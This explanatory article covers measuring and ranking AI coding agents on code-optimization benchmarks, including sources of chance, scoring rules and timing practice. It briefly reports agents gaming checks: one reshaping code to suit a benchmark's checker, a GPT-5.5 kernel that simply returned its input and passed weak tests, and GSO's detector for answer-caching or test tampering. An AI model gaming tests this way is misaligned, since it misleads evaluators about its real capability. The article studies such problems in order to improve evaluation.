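# Telling luck from skill when comparing AI agents that optimize code

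## What an optimization score measures and where chance enters

A coding agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. Most tests of coding agents involve repairing bugs or adding features. A newer group of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them) measures how much faster agents can make a working program run without changing what it computes. The result on one task is a speedup, the old running time divided by the new one, so a program that took 12 seconds and now takes 10 has a speedup of 1.2. Leaderboards combine each agent's results on all tasks into one score and rank the agents by it.

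The top entry may be the best optimizer, but it may also have been given tasks that happened to suit it, found a good idea in the one attempt that counted, or run on hardware that favoured its particular change.

### One task from start to finish

Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, built 102 tasks by searching the histories of 10 software projects for changes by human developers that made the code substantially faster. Each task starts from the code just before one of these changes. The agent receives this codebase, a build script and one performance test, which runs a realistic workload such as generating text with a small language model. It then has up to three hours with a file editor and a terminal, and can read the code, measure where the time goes, edit, rebuild and measure again. Finally, it submits its code changes as a patch.

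The evaluators apply the patch to the original code and run all of the task's performance tests, including those the agent never saw. The tests check that the program still gives the right outputs and time it. An attempt succeeds if the patch applies cleanly, the outputs are right and the program runs at least 95% as fast as it does with the human developer's own change, called the reference patch. Shetty and colleagues gave each agent three separate attempts at every task. A benchmark run consists of one attempt at every task.

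A bug-fixing benchmark tests only whether a patch is correct. An optimization benchmark also requires the patch to improve performance, judged against a human expert's optimization (*PerfAgent*, 2026). The strongest model that Shetty and colleagues tested in 2025, Claude 4.0, produced a correct patch on 70% of tasks but matched the expert on fewer than 5%. Newer agents do far better. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 450 tasks from GSO and a similar benchmark, SWE-fficiency. On 384 of them, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the reference patch.

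Speed is also harder to score than correctness. Repeating a correctness test on the same patch nearly always gives the same result, but repeated timings differ, for causes that include processor scheduling, the state of the cache, competition for memory bandwidth and fine details of the hardware (Chen and colleagues). A speedup also depends on the workload. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) times each patch on inputs of several sizes and kinds, because a single combined figure can hide a slowdown at some sizes. Sometimes it is unclear whether a gain should count at all. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that studied how the benchmark's checker exercised the program and then reshaped the code to suit the checker. Tuning a program to its known workload can be sound engineering, so such gains have to be judged case by case.

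### One result as a sum

Statisticians deal with a mixture of influences like this by writing the result as a sum, with one term for each influence. For running times the sum works best on the natural logarithm of the speedup. A program that becomes twice as fast has a log speedup of 0.69, one that becomes twice as slow has −0.69, and the two average to zero, as they should. (The plain speedups, 2 and 0.5, average to 1.25, a gain where there was none.) For small changes the logarithm is close to the percentage, so 0.02 means about 2%. One attempt at one task then gives:

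log speedup = overall average + agent effect + task effect + agent-by-task effect + attempt effect + setup effect + timing error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overall average is 0.50 and the agent is a little better than most (+0.10). The task has an easy speedup available (+0.40), but of a kind this agent tends to miss (−0.15). The attempt goes well (+0.20), the setup slightly favors the patch (+0.02), and timing error slightly lowers the score (−0.01). The total is 1.06, which is a speedup of 2.9. If the attempt had gone equally badly (−0.20 instead of +0.20), the same agent would have reached a speedup of 1.9 on the same task. The agent's overall skill, which a ranking is meant to measure, contributed 0.10 of the total.

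**The agent effect** is how much better or worse than average an agent does across all tasks. It reflects the model and scaffold together. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) split the results of 22 agent benchmarks into a sum much like this one and estimated how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences. The share was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models when scaffolds were treated as interchangeable. A ranking of agents is therefore poor evidence for a ranking of models. Their data cover whether an agent solved a task, not how fast the code ran, but the same caution applies to optimization scores.

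**The task effect** is how much room for improvement a task gives every agent. It can vary widely, since one program may allow a tenfold gain and another only 5%. It cancels out of a comparison if both agents face the same tasks with the same weights, which is the best reason to require this.

**The agent-by-task effect**, the advantage an agent has on some tasks and lacks on others, does not cancel. Cui and colleagues ran the model Opus 4.7 in two scaffolds, OpenCode and Claude Code, on twelve tasks. On an image-processing task, OpenCode reached a speedup of 4.3 and Claude Code 10.7. On a text-processing task, OpenCode reached 23.5 and Claude Code 1.04. Over all twelve tasks, OpenCode led with a geometric mean (the average taken on the log scale) of 7.4 against 6.7. Without the text-processing task, Claude Code leads by about 18%, calculated from the published figures, so a different sample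 of tasks could easily have reversed the order.

**The attempt effect** comes from what the agent happened to do this time. Models choose their words partly at random, and a small early difference can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts at the same bug that began with the same 93 tokens, or word fragments. Then one attempt began searching a particular file and the other the whole directory. The first attempt failed and the second succeeded, even though the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan and colleagues, 2025) adds sources of randomness outside the model, such as tool errors, timeouts, retries and slow or rate-limited services.

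With one attempt per task, nobody can separate the attempt effect from the agent-by-task effect. Claude Code's 1.04 on text processing may reflect a steady weakness or one unlucky attempt. A small side experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests that attempts can vary enough to change which agent wins. On a machine-learning task, Codex with GPT-5.5 reached 10.8 in one fresh session and 7.8 in another, while Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached 10.4 and 9.6. Codex was ahead in the first pair of sessions and Claude Code in the second. Cui and colleagues call their single-attempt results "descriptive snapshots rather than statistically stable rankings".

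**The setup effect** comes from the machine and everything installed on it. A speedup is a ratio, so a machine that runs everything at half speed doesn't change it. Going from 10 seconds to 8 and going from 20 seconds to 16 are both speedups of 1.25. The speedup changes when the setup affects the old and new versions differently, for example when the processor has instructions that only the new version uses, or when the memory layout happens to suit one of the two. **Timing error** is the slight variation in measured times that remains when the same two versions run again in the same setup.

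The sum covers only attempts that yield a working patch. An attempt that breaks the program has no meaningful speedup, so the scoring rule must specify how to count it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) handles a related problem by analyzing first whether a run made a genuine attempt at the task, then how much scores vary among the runs that did.

### Error that shrinks and error that stays

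Repeating a measurement reduces some of these disturbances but not others. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably across repetitions. Highs and lows offset each other, so the average of n independent repetitions has a typical random error √n times smaller than that of a single one. The JCGM defines systematic error, commonly called bias, as the part that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". The average of a thousand repetitions can be very precise and still contain this bias.

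Whether the setup effect averages out depends on how the experimenter spreads timings across containers (isolated software environments). Sarıkayak and colleagues distinguish noise within one container from differences between fresh containers, which arise from the state of the processor and the layout of memory. Suppose timings within a container vary by 3% and containers differ by 2%. A hundred timings in a single container leave an error of about 2.0%, nearly all of it from that container's own offset. Splitting the hundred timings evenly across ten fresh containers reduces the error to about 0.7%, because the offset now varies and averages out. Anything that all ten containers share, such as the processor model, still affects the result.

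Pass/fail scoring can also be biased. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of general programming tasks, found about 30% of the tasks broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned and so rejected correct work, while others checked so little that incomplete work passed. Rerunning such a test gives the same wrong result. Optimization benchmarks also rely on correctness tests, so they can have this problem in addition to timing errors. Repetition also wouldn't have exposed the code that one agent in PERFOPT-Bench reshaped to suit the checker, since more timings would only have confirmed its speed.

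### Capability as an expected result

An agent's capability is the average result it would reach over infinitely many fresh attempts with a stated set of tasks, time limit, scaffold and type of machine. One benchmark run is a single draw from the distribution of those results. The percentage on a leaderboard is often called pass@1, the probability of solving a task in one attempt, but as Bjarnason and colleagues point out, most researchers run the agent once per task and report the result. The reported percentage is therefore an estimate of that probability and is partly due to chance.

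The stated conditions have to settle whether the tasks are the whole point or a sample. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST, keep apart performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark and performance on the wider universe of questions like them. Two models can differ significantly in the first sense and not in the second, according to NIST's *New Report*, the institute's announcement of the work. The arithmetic shows why. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a result (the square of its typical spread) into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to the model's varying answers. With T tasks and k attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

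(task variance + attempt variance ÷ k) ÷ T

Extra attempts shrink only the second part. If the claim is only about these T tasks, the first part doesn't apply, and enough attempts will show whether the claim is true. If the claim is about optimization work in general, the first part also matters, and more tasks will reduce it. Comparing two agents task by task also reduces the first part, because the task difficulty that both agents share cancels out, leaving only the agent-by-task effect.

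### Two identical agents, three points apart

Suppose two identical agents, A and B, each have a true capability of 40% on a benchmark of 500 tasks, where the score is the percentage of tasks on which an agent matches the reference patch. Single runs scatter around 40% with a typical distance of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for bug-fixing agents on a benchmark of that size. By chance, agent A scores 42% and agent B scores 39%.

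The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the average that endless repetition would give. It is 1.5 points for each score. The difference between the scores has a larger standard error, √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points, because chance affects both scores.

A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here it runs from −1.2 to 7.2 points, so the data are reasonably consistent with no difference and also with a large one. Across many studies, intervals built this way contain the true value 95% of the time if their assumptions hold. This one contains the true difference, which is zero.

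The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, if there were no true difference and every other assumption held. For a difference of 3 points with a standard error of 2.1, it is 0.16, so identical agents would score at least 3 points apart in about one comparison out of six. If the agents are identical, the probability that there is no difference is 1, but the p-value is still 0.16. People often confuse the two. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation tests all of its assumptions at once, including the assumption that nobody chose the result for presentation because it looked good. In this setting, it also assumes that the setup favoured neither agent.

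The p-value depends on the precision of the estimate as well as the size of the gap. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, the observed difference is 3 in both of two studies. The first has a standard error of 2 and a p-value of 0.13, and the second has a standard error of 1 and a p-value of 0.003. Only the second result is statistically significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05.

*Power* is the probability, calculated before a study, that the study will detect a difference of a given size if that difference is real. Suppose agent A really is three points better. With one benchmark run per agent, the power is only 29%, meaning a 29% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05. Four runs each cut the standard error of the difference to 1.06 points and raise the power to 81%. With only 102 tasks, as in GSO, the same amount of luck per task would give single-run scores a standard deviation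 of about 3.3 points instead of 1.5, and reaching 81% power would take about twenty runs of each agent.

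## Stating the claim and choosing the score

The same patches can put agent A ahead under one scoring rule and agent B ahead under another. Experimenters who pick the rule after seeing the results can, even in good faith, pick the one that makes their favorite win. They therefore need to write down their claim and scoring rule before the first run.

### What to fix before the first run

A developer who runs an agent once and uses whatever it submits cares about the average single-attempt result, while a company that runs ten attempts, tests all the patches and keeps the fastest cares about the best of ten. These results can differ widely. In *KernelBench*, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and timed them against the standard versions in the software library PyTorch. On the 100 mid-level tasks, DeepSeek-V3 beat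 PyTorch 4% of the time with one attempt per task. When it had 100 attempts per task, at least one beat PyTorch on 37% of the tasks.

Suppose an agent made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded. The chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. *KernelZero* (2026) applies this formula to kernels, with an attempt counting as a success only if the kernel is both correct and fast enough. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

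In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) chose single attempts for their benchmark. They argue that a human expert also submits one change for review, and that an agent can try many ideas within one attempt. A benchmark can also report both kinds of result. *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark that gives each model five tries per task, ranks models by the mean and also reports the best and worst tries.

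The budget needs the same care, because the same number of attempts may cost much more with one agent than with another. Suppose agent A costs $1 per attempt and reaches the pass mark 10% of the time, while agent B costs $4 and reaches it 25% of the time. With one attempt each, B is more likely to succeed. But $4 buys four attempts from A, and if they are independent, at least one succeeds 34% of the time. Which agent is better depends on whether the user is short of money or time, and on whether the user can tell which of A's four patches to keep.

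How an agent is allowed to divide its budget also affects its score. Shetty and colleagues compared eight attempts of 50 steps with one attempt of 400 steps. On the GSO tasks, o4-mini solved 8.8% with the eight short attempts and 2.0% with the long one, while Claude 3.5 solved 11.8% and 5.0%. Two agents with the same model and the same limit on total steps could therefore score very differently. SWE-fficiency limits each attempt to three hours and 100 actions, and in one of its two scaffolds it also caps spending at $1 per task.

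The claim should also be explicit about whether it covers only the tasks tested or similar tasks too. The range of similar tasks can be narrower than it sounds. For example, 70 of GSO's 102 tasks come from two Python libraries, numpy and pandas.

Some attempts fail through no fault of the agent. Epoch AI describes a clear rule for the coding benchmark DeepSWE that counts running out of time or context (the text a model can hold at once) as a failure but ignores errors by the model's provider or the test infrastructure. A scoring rule should also cover patches that exploit the test. GSO's leaderboard now has a separate column that lowers a model's score when a detector finds deceptive optimizations, such as storing answers in advance or tampering with the test program.

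### Counting the tasks that reach a mark

The simplest score is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds. GSO works this way, but each task has several performance tests, so the benchmark first has to combine them. For each test i, let s_i be the running time with the reference patch divided by the running time with the agent's patch. Shetty and colleagues combine the n tests with a harmonic mean:

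S = n ÷ (1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + … + 1/s_n)

S must reach GSO's 95% threshold. Chen and colleagues describe the threshold as matching the reference patch, but GSO's paper and leaderboard both use 95%. The official score, Opt@1, estimates the share of tasks passed with a single attempt.

The harmonic mean is meant to catch patches that speed up one test at the expense of another. If two tests have speedup ratios of 0.1 and 1,000, their geometric mean is 10, which suggests a large speedup even though one test now takes ten times as long. Their harmonic mean is 0.2, so the patch fails. Shetty and colleagues saw agents make such lopsided optimizations.

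KernelBench uses a similar count, fast_p, with PyTorch as the yardstick instead of an expert's patch:

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) ÷ (number of tasks)

With p = 0, this is the share of kernels that are correct, and with p = 1, it is the share that are both correct and faster than PyTorch. "Faster than PyTorch" also needs a definition, because the comparison depends on PyTorch's settings. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned on a faster arithmetic mode that PyTorch offers on recent Nvidia chips. On the mid-level tasks, this change to the baseline alone lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88.

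Counts are easy to understand, and no single task can dominate them, but they discard a lot of information about the size of each speedup. In *SWE-fficiency*, a later article on the benchmark, Ma and Reddi (2026) ask whether an agent has succeeded if it made a function 1.1 times as fast and an expert made it 10 times as fast. Under fast_1, both count as full successes, while under GSO's rule the agent's patch scores no higher than an empty one.

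When a patch's true performance is close to the pass mark, timing noise can determine whether it passes. Suppose the measured ratio on a task has a typical random error of 3%, and a patch is truly 2% short of the mark. The patch passes whenever the error is at least 2% in its favor, which happens about a quarter of the time if errors are normally distributed. A patch truly 2% above the mark fails equally often. If ten of GSO's tasks are this close, the number passed will typically vary by about 1.4 from one timing session to the next, or 1.3 percentage points on the leaderboard, even though the patches are the same.

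Setting the mark at 95% helps when a patch is exactly as fast as the expert's. Such a patch would fail half the time if the mark were 100%, but with a mark of 95% and the same 3% noise, it fails just under 5% of the time. The drawback is that some slightly slower patches also pass.

### Why log speedups are averaged

A score can instead use the size of every speedup. The plain average is a poor choice because one huge value can dominate it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had to write a kernel that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test data contained no negative numbers, so its kernel, which just returned the input, passed the standard tests with a speedup of 374. If the other 99 tasks in a set of 100 had speedups of exactly 1, this result would raise the plain average to 4.7.

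The geometric mean, which averages the log speedups and converts the result back, is much less sensitive:

geometric mean = exp((ln s_1 + ln s_2 + … + ln s_N) ÷ N)

In the same example it is 1.06. (Better correctness tests are still the right remedy for a kernel that doesn't do its job.)

A second reason to use logarithms is that the result doesn't depend on which program's running times are used as the unit. Suppose program A is ten times as fast as B on one workload and B is ten times as fast as A on another. If we divide B's times by A's, we get 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so B looks about five times as slow. If we divide A's times by B's, A looks about five times as slow. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, shows this reversal, and *How not to lie with statistics*, a paper on summarizing benchmark results, recommends the geometric mean, which is 1 in both cases.

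Dividing each agent's speedup by the expert's speedup on the same task changes all the agents' geometric means by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. On the log scale, the gap between two agents is the average of their gaps on individual tasks, so the task effect cancels.

The geometric mean has a real weakness, as GSO's example of 0.1 and 1,000 shows: a large gain can hide a serious slowdown. Shetty and colleagues considered a version that subtracts a penalty for uneven results:

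exp(μ − 0.5γσ²)

Here μ is the mean of the log speedups, σ² is their variance and γ sets the size of the penalty. They rejected this score because it also penalizes large gains. With γ = 1, a patch with speedups of 1 and 100 on two tests would score 0.71, which implies a slowdown even though neither test ran slower.

The median, the middle value when the tasks' scores are sorted, is even less sensitive to extremes. It is useful for describing the typical task, but it is a poor main score for an agent that may break the code, because an agent that fails on 40% of the tasks can have the same median as one that fails on none.

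### What an incorrect patch is worth

All of these averages need a separate rule for patches that fail their tests. One option is to leave those patches out and report correctness separately, as Zhang and colleagues do. The average then describes only the working patches, but agents are no longer compared on the same tasks, and an agent may look better because it failed the hard ones.

*SWE-Perf*, by He, Liu and colleagues (2025), is a benchmark of 140 tasks from nine software projects. It times each relevant test 20 times before and after the patch. It then reduces the "before" times by 1%, 2% and so on, and records the largest reduction at which the patched version is still significantly faster. This gives a cautious estimate of the gain, which is averaged over all 140 tasks, with failed patches counted as zero.

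When the models received the relevant files directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average gain of 1.48% across all tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 1.24%. But Gemini's patches were correct on 84% of tasks and Claude's on 61%. Averaging over only the correct patches, as He and colleagues do in a separate analysis, puts Claude ahead, at about 2.0% to Gemini's 1.8%. Either model could therefore be described as "better at optimization", Gemini because it was more useful on this set of tasks and Claude because its patches had larger average gains when they were correct.

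Another option is to count a failed patch as no change, a speedup of 1, since a careful team would reject the patch and keep the old code. This can produce odd results when working patches are often slower than the baseline. On KernelBench's simplest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had correct kernels for 75% of the tasks, and those kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 0.53. Counting its failures as 1 would raise the mean to 0.62, and more failures would raise it further. Correct patches that slow the program down should also count as 1 if users would reject them, but should keep their low scores if users might not notice the slowdown.

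### SWE-fficiency and the harmonic mean

SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks from nine Python libraries. In each one, the agent gets a slow workload and has to make it faster without breaking the library's own tests. The score for a task is the speedup ratio:

SR = agent's speedup ÷ expert's speedup

If the expert reached a speedup of 5 and the agent 1.2, the ratio is 0.24. An empty patch or one that fails the tests counts as leaving the program unchanged, so its ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. The leaderboard replaces any ratio below 0.001 with 0.001, the floor, and combines the N tasks with a harmonic mean:

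score = N ÷ (1/SR_1 + 1/SR_2 + … + 1/SR_N)

The score can be read in terms of waiting time. The speedup ratio is the running time with the expert's patch divided by the running time with the agent's. If every workload is scaled to take one minute with the expert's patch, then, ignoring the floor, the score is the total time with the experts' patches divided by the total time with the agent's. In the original tests, GPT-5 beat the expert on 46% of the tasks but scored only 0.150, so the scaled workloads took an average of 6.7 minutes each with its patches.

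A few tasks can account for most of that time. Suppose an agent exactly matches the expert on 497 tasks and gets the floor value on one. The matched tasks take 497 minutes and the last one takes 1,000, so the score is 498 ÷ 1,497 = 0.33 instead of 1.00. The geometric mean would be 0.99, the median 1.00 and the share of tasks matching the expert 99.8%. The agent can't make up the loss on other tasks, because even if its other 497 programs ran instantly, the score would be 498 ÷ 1,000, just under 0.5.

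An agent's ratio can be close to the floor even if the agent didn't make the program worse. If the expert made a program 700 times as fast and the agent didn't change it, the agent's ratio is 1/700, or about 0.0014.

### One set of patches, several rankings

Chen and colleagues measured how much these choices affect real leaderboards. As of April 2026, eight submissions appeared on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, all using the OpenHands scaffold with different models. The two leaderboards ranked 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions in opposite orders. GPT-5, for example, was seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

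| Model | GSO: tasks passed | SWE-fficiency: official score | SWE-fficiency: floor raised to 0.5 | Median speedup ratio | Tasks faster than the expert, of 498 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 0.952 | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 0.944 | 1.004 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.904 | 0.986 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.888 | 0.993 | 235 |
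| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 0.116 | 0.767 | 0.858 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 0.106 | 0.818 | 0.919 | 185 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.867 | 0.950 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.613 | 0.497 | 38 |

The disagreement could come from the tasks, from luck in the attempts or from the scoring rules. To test the effect of the rules, Chen and colleagues rescored the unchanged SWE-fficiency patches and timings by counting the tasks that reached the reference patch, as GSO does. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, rose from 0.452 to 0.762, and reversed pairs fell from 9 to 6. When they instead applied the harmonic mean to the GSO results, the correlation fell to 0.238 and the reversals rose to 11. Correlations based on eight submissions are rough, but the scoring rule clearly accounts for part of the disagreement,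 and the six remaining reversals must have other causes.

They also calculated each task's weight in the official SWE-fficiency score, which is its share of the sum of 1/SR. The worst ten of the 498 tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight, depending on the submission. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with an SR of 0.00134 accounted for 33.6%. Matching the expert on that task would have raised the model's score from 0.225 to about 0.34. That increase depends on one attempt at one task and is nearly as large as the gap between first and seventh place.

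Chen and colleagues then raised the floor from 0.001 to 0.5. In the earlier example, each task now counts as two minutes at most, so the worst failure adds one minute. A perfect result saves at most one minute, so the largest penalty and the largest reward are about equal. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs changed order. The patches and timings were the same, so the new floor alone caused these changes. Gemini 3 Pro, which has a higher median than GPT-5 and beats the expert on more tasks, moved from five places below GPT-5 to one place above it.

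### How harsh the penalty should be

The first argument for a harsh penalty is the user's waiting time. If each workload takes one minute with the expert's code and a user runs them all equally often, the user will spend most of the day waiting for the few that the agent leaves hundreds of times slower. Finishing another hundred slightly early saves little time in comparison. Expertise also matters most where the missed speedup is large. Ma and colleagues found that agents often stop after a small improvement, and a score that limits the penalty for stopping early would make this habit harder to see. With a floor of 0.5, an agent that reaches a speedup of 1.1 where the expert reached 10 gets the same score as one that reaches 4.9.

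Ma and colleagues add that a score based on the share of tasks solved will eventually approach 100% and stop separating good agents, whereas ratios to the expert can keep rising above 1. This is a good argument against counting passes, but it equally supports using the geometric mean, which needs no harsh penalty.

Chen and colleagues accept that penalizing severe slowdowns is reasonable, but they point out a problem with the score, which is that a reader can't tell from it whether an agent is weak in general or did badly on a handful of tasks. Luck also has a much larger effect when ten tasks carry most of the weight, because the benchmark then behaves in some ways like one with far fewer than 498 tasks. And a 700-fold speedup that the expert happened to find in one library isn't obviously worth more than equalling the expert on several hundred other tasks.

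A harsh penalty makes sense when a very slow case would cause serious problems, such as delaying a whole system, and when there are enough attempts to measure those cases well. Chen and colleagues don't recommend 0.5 as the correct floor, and any fixed floor will be somewhat arbitrary. The average log speedup is a better default for comparing general optimization skill. Failed patches can count as no change, but reports should also give the share of patches that are incorrect and the share that slow the program down, because the average can hide both. The share of tasks on which an agent reaches an expert's level is a more direct measure of whether it can replace the expert's work.

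A complete claim might then read: "Agent A has a higher average log speedup than agent B on these 102 tasks and this type of machine, when each agent gets one attempt per task, limited to three hours and $5. Incorrect patches and timeouts count as a speedup of 1. Attempts interrupted by a provider's outage restart from scratch." An experimenter who writes this down in advance can still calculate the other scores afterwards, but can't quietly make one of them the main result.

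## Timing a program: how to repeat and what to average

Whatever the scoring rule, an error in either of the two running times behind a speedup goes straight into the score. To time a patch, an experimenter runs the original and the patched program on the same workload and the same machine, in these steps:

1. Check that the patched program gives the right outputs, including on inputs that the agent never saw.
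2. Clear other work off the machine and fix the processor's clock speed at a level it can sustain.
3. Start one version in a new process (a fresh running copy of the program), let it warm up, and time one or more iterations of the workload.
4. Repeat step 3 in many processes, switching between the two versions in random order.
5. Average the iterations within each process, then average the process averages for each version.
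6. Divide the old average by the new one and calculate a confidence interval for the result.

### Warm-up

The first iterations in a process are usually slower than later ones because the computer is still loading code and data and filling its caches, the small, fast memories close to the processor. In languages such as Java, a just-in-time compiler also translates heavily used code into faster machine code while the program runs.

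Whether to discard this warm-up depends on how people use the program. A command-line tool that finishes in half a second is still warming up when it exits, so each measurement should be one complete run in a new process. A server may run for weeks, so its first minute hardly matters and can be discarded.

Kalibera and Jones (2013), in *Rigorous Benchmarking in Reasonable Time*, call a program *initialised* once the obvious start-up costs are over, and *independent* once the time of one iteration no longer helps to predict the time of the next. To find when programs become independent, they ran 300 iterations of each benchmark in DaCapo, a suite of Java programs, and plotted the times in their original order and in shuffled order. Shuffling removes drifts, sudden steps and alternation between fast and slow iterations, so a visible difference between the plots means that the iterations are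 not yet independent. Over half of the benchmarks became independent in a reasonable time. For the others, Kalibera and Jones recommend taking the same iteration, such as the fifth, from every process.

Many harnesses (the scripts that run, check and time a program) try to detect the end of warm-up automatically, by waiting until several consecutive timings are close together. Such rules can end warm-up much too late or too early. On one machine, a rule of this kind needed up to 247 iterations to classify the text-search benchmark lusearch9 as warm, though its iterations were independent after five. With other benchmarks, automatic rules stopped before the program was initialised.

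### Clock speed, background load and cloud machines

Processors change their clock speed with temperature, power use and load. In *What Irregularity Costs*, Korolev (2026) compared versions of one GPU program written in three languages. During one session, the GPU's clock rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz. If a harness had timed every run of the original program at the start of that session and every run of the patched program at the end, a patch that changed nothing could have shown a speedup of up to 1.8x. Alternating runs of the original and patched programs spreads this drift across both.

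Other programs on the machine compete with the timed program for the processor, caches and memory. Agent benchmarks face this problem in practice because giving each agent a whole GPU is wasteful. In *KREX*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that one typical agent kept its GPU busy for only 3.4% of a session. But when eight timing jobs shared a GPU without protection, the measured times were 1.5 to 3.2 times as long as when each job ran alone.

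The extra time doesn't cancel out of a comparison, because it depends on what the neighbouring jobs are doing. In one session without sharing, an agent's best kernel took 49.0 microseconds and its closest rival took 50.3. With 64 agents sharing the hardware, the same kernels measured 53.9 and 49.3, so an agent relying on these numbers would have kept the slower one. Sharing reversed six of the ten pairwise rankings among the agent's candidates, while a second run without sharing reproduced the original order. Repeating the measurements under the same load wouldn't have helped, since contention tends to lengthen all of them.

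The timed loop in a typical job took 0.22 of 2.6 seconds. The rest was start-up, compilation and correctness checks, which can safely overlap with other work. Feng and colleagues' system therefore pauses the other jobs only during the timed loop. It completed up to 3.4 times as many jobs as a system that reserved the GPU for each whole job. For kernels that ran for more than 10 milliseconds, 95% of the timings were inflated by no more than 0.3%.

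On rented cloud machines, the experimenter can't see or pause other customers' programs running on the same hardware, and two machines sold as the same type may differ in speed. The usual remedy, described in *μOpTime* (Japke, Grambow and colleagues, 2025), is to rent several machines, run every test on each and shuffle the order so that no version always runs first. When testing a patch, the experimenter should run both versions on every machine. If the old program runs on one machine and the new program on another, the measured difference also includes the difference between the machines.

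Repeating measurements takes time, but some tests need fewer repetitions than others. Japke and colleagues used one full set of measurements to find the smallest number of repetitions that gave stable results for each test. For three projects in the programming language Go, this cut the measuring time by a median of 76.8%, and at least 80% of the results stayed within 3% of those from the full set.

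### Minimum, median or mean

Repeated timings of a program usually cluster near a lower limit, with a tail of slower ones. Chen, Revels and Edelman argue in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments* that the minimum is the best summary of such data. In their model, a measured time is the program's own time plus delays, such as interruptions by the operating system, plus a small timer error. Delays only add time, so the shortest measurement contains the least delay.

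They support the argument with 100 trials of a very short program, each with 10,000 timings. The trials fell into two clusters, and the mean and median depended on which cluster a trial landed in, but the minimum did not. Their model also explains why it isn't enough to time a loop of 1,000 executions and divide by 1,000. This makes the timer error negligible, but delays that recur throughout the loop stay in the average.

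The argument holds only if the delays come from outside the program, but much of the variation in real software comes from inside. *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation* (Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout, 2007) compared five garbage collectors, which reclaim unused memory in a Java program. On a database benchmark, SemiSpace was clearly ahead of GenCopy when each collector was judged by the best of its 30 runs. But that lead came from at least one very good run among many ordinary ones, and the two averages were very close.

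Georges and colleagues then tested how often common summaries mislead. They compared every pair of garbage collectors on 14 programs with 21 memory sizes, first using a summary such as the best of three runs, then using 95% confidence intervals from 30 process starts. They called a summary misleading if it showed a difference of at least a set threshold, such as 1%, while the confidence intervals overlapped. For start-up times, summaries were misleading in up to 16% of comparisons, and some put the collectors in the wrong order in more than 3%. For warmed-up programs, common summaries were misleading in more than 20% of comparisons with a 1% threshold and more than 5% with a 3% threshold.

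For start-up times, the mean and median were consistently more accurate than the fastest, second-fastest or slowest run, and only they improved with more runs. Accuracy was judged against an interval around a mean, which favors the mean somewhat but doesn't explain why the fastest of 30 runs was no more reliable than the fastest of three.

The right summary depends on which slow runs count as part of the program's performance. Suppose the original program always takes 1.5 seconds. A patch adds a cache that cuts this to 1 second in nine runs out of ten, but the tenth run rebuilds the cache and takes 11 seconds. The speedup is 1.5 when calculated from the minimum or the median. But the mean time is now 2 seconds, so somebody who runs the program all day gets a speedup of 0.75.

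The mean is the best default for a claim about time or cost. The median is useful when the experimenter can't prevent outside interruptions from spoiling a few timings. The minimum suits short, deterministic code, especially for detecting small changes between versions. The minimum keeps falling as the number of timings grows, so both versions need the same number of timings.

### A thousand iterations in one process

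Some things that affect the timing of every iteration are decided once, when the process starts, such as where the operating system places the program in memory and, in Java, which functions the compiler optimizes early on. Like the offset of a single container, these effects don't average out over more iterations in the same process.

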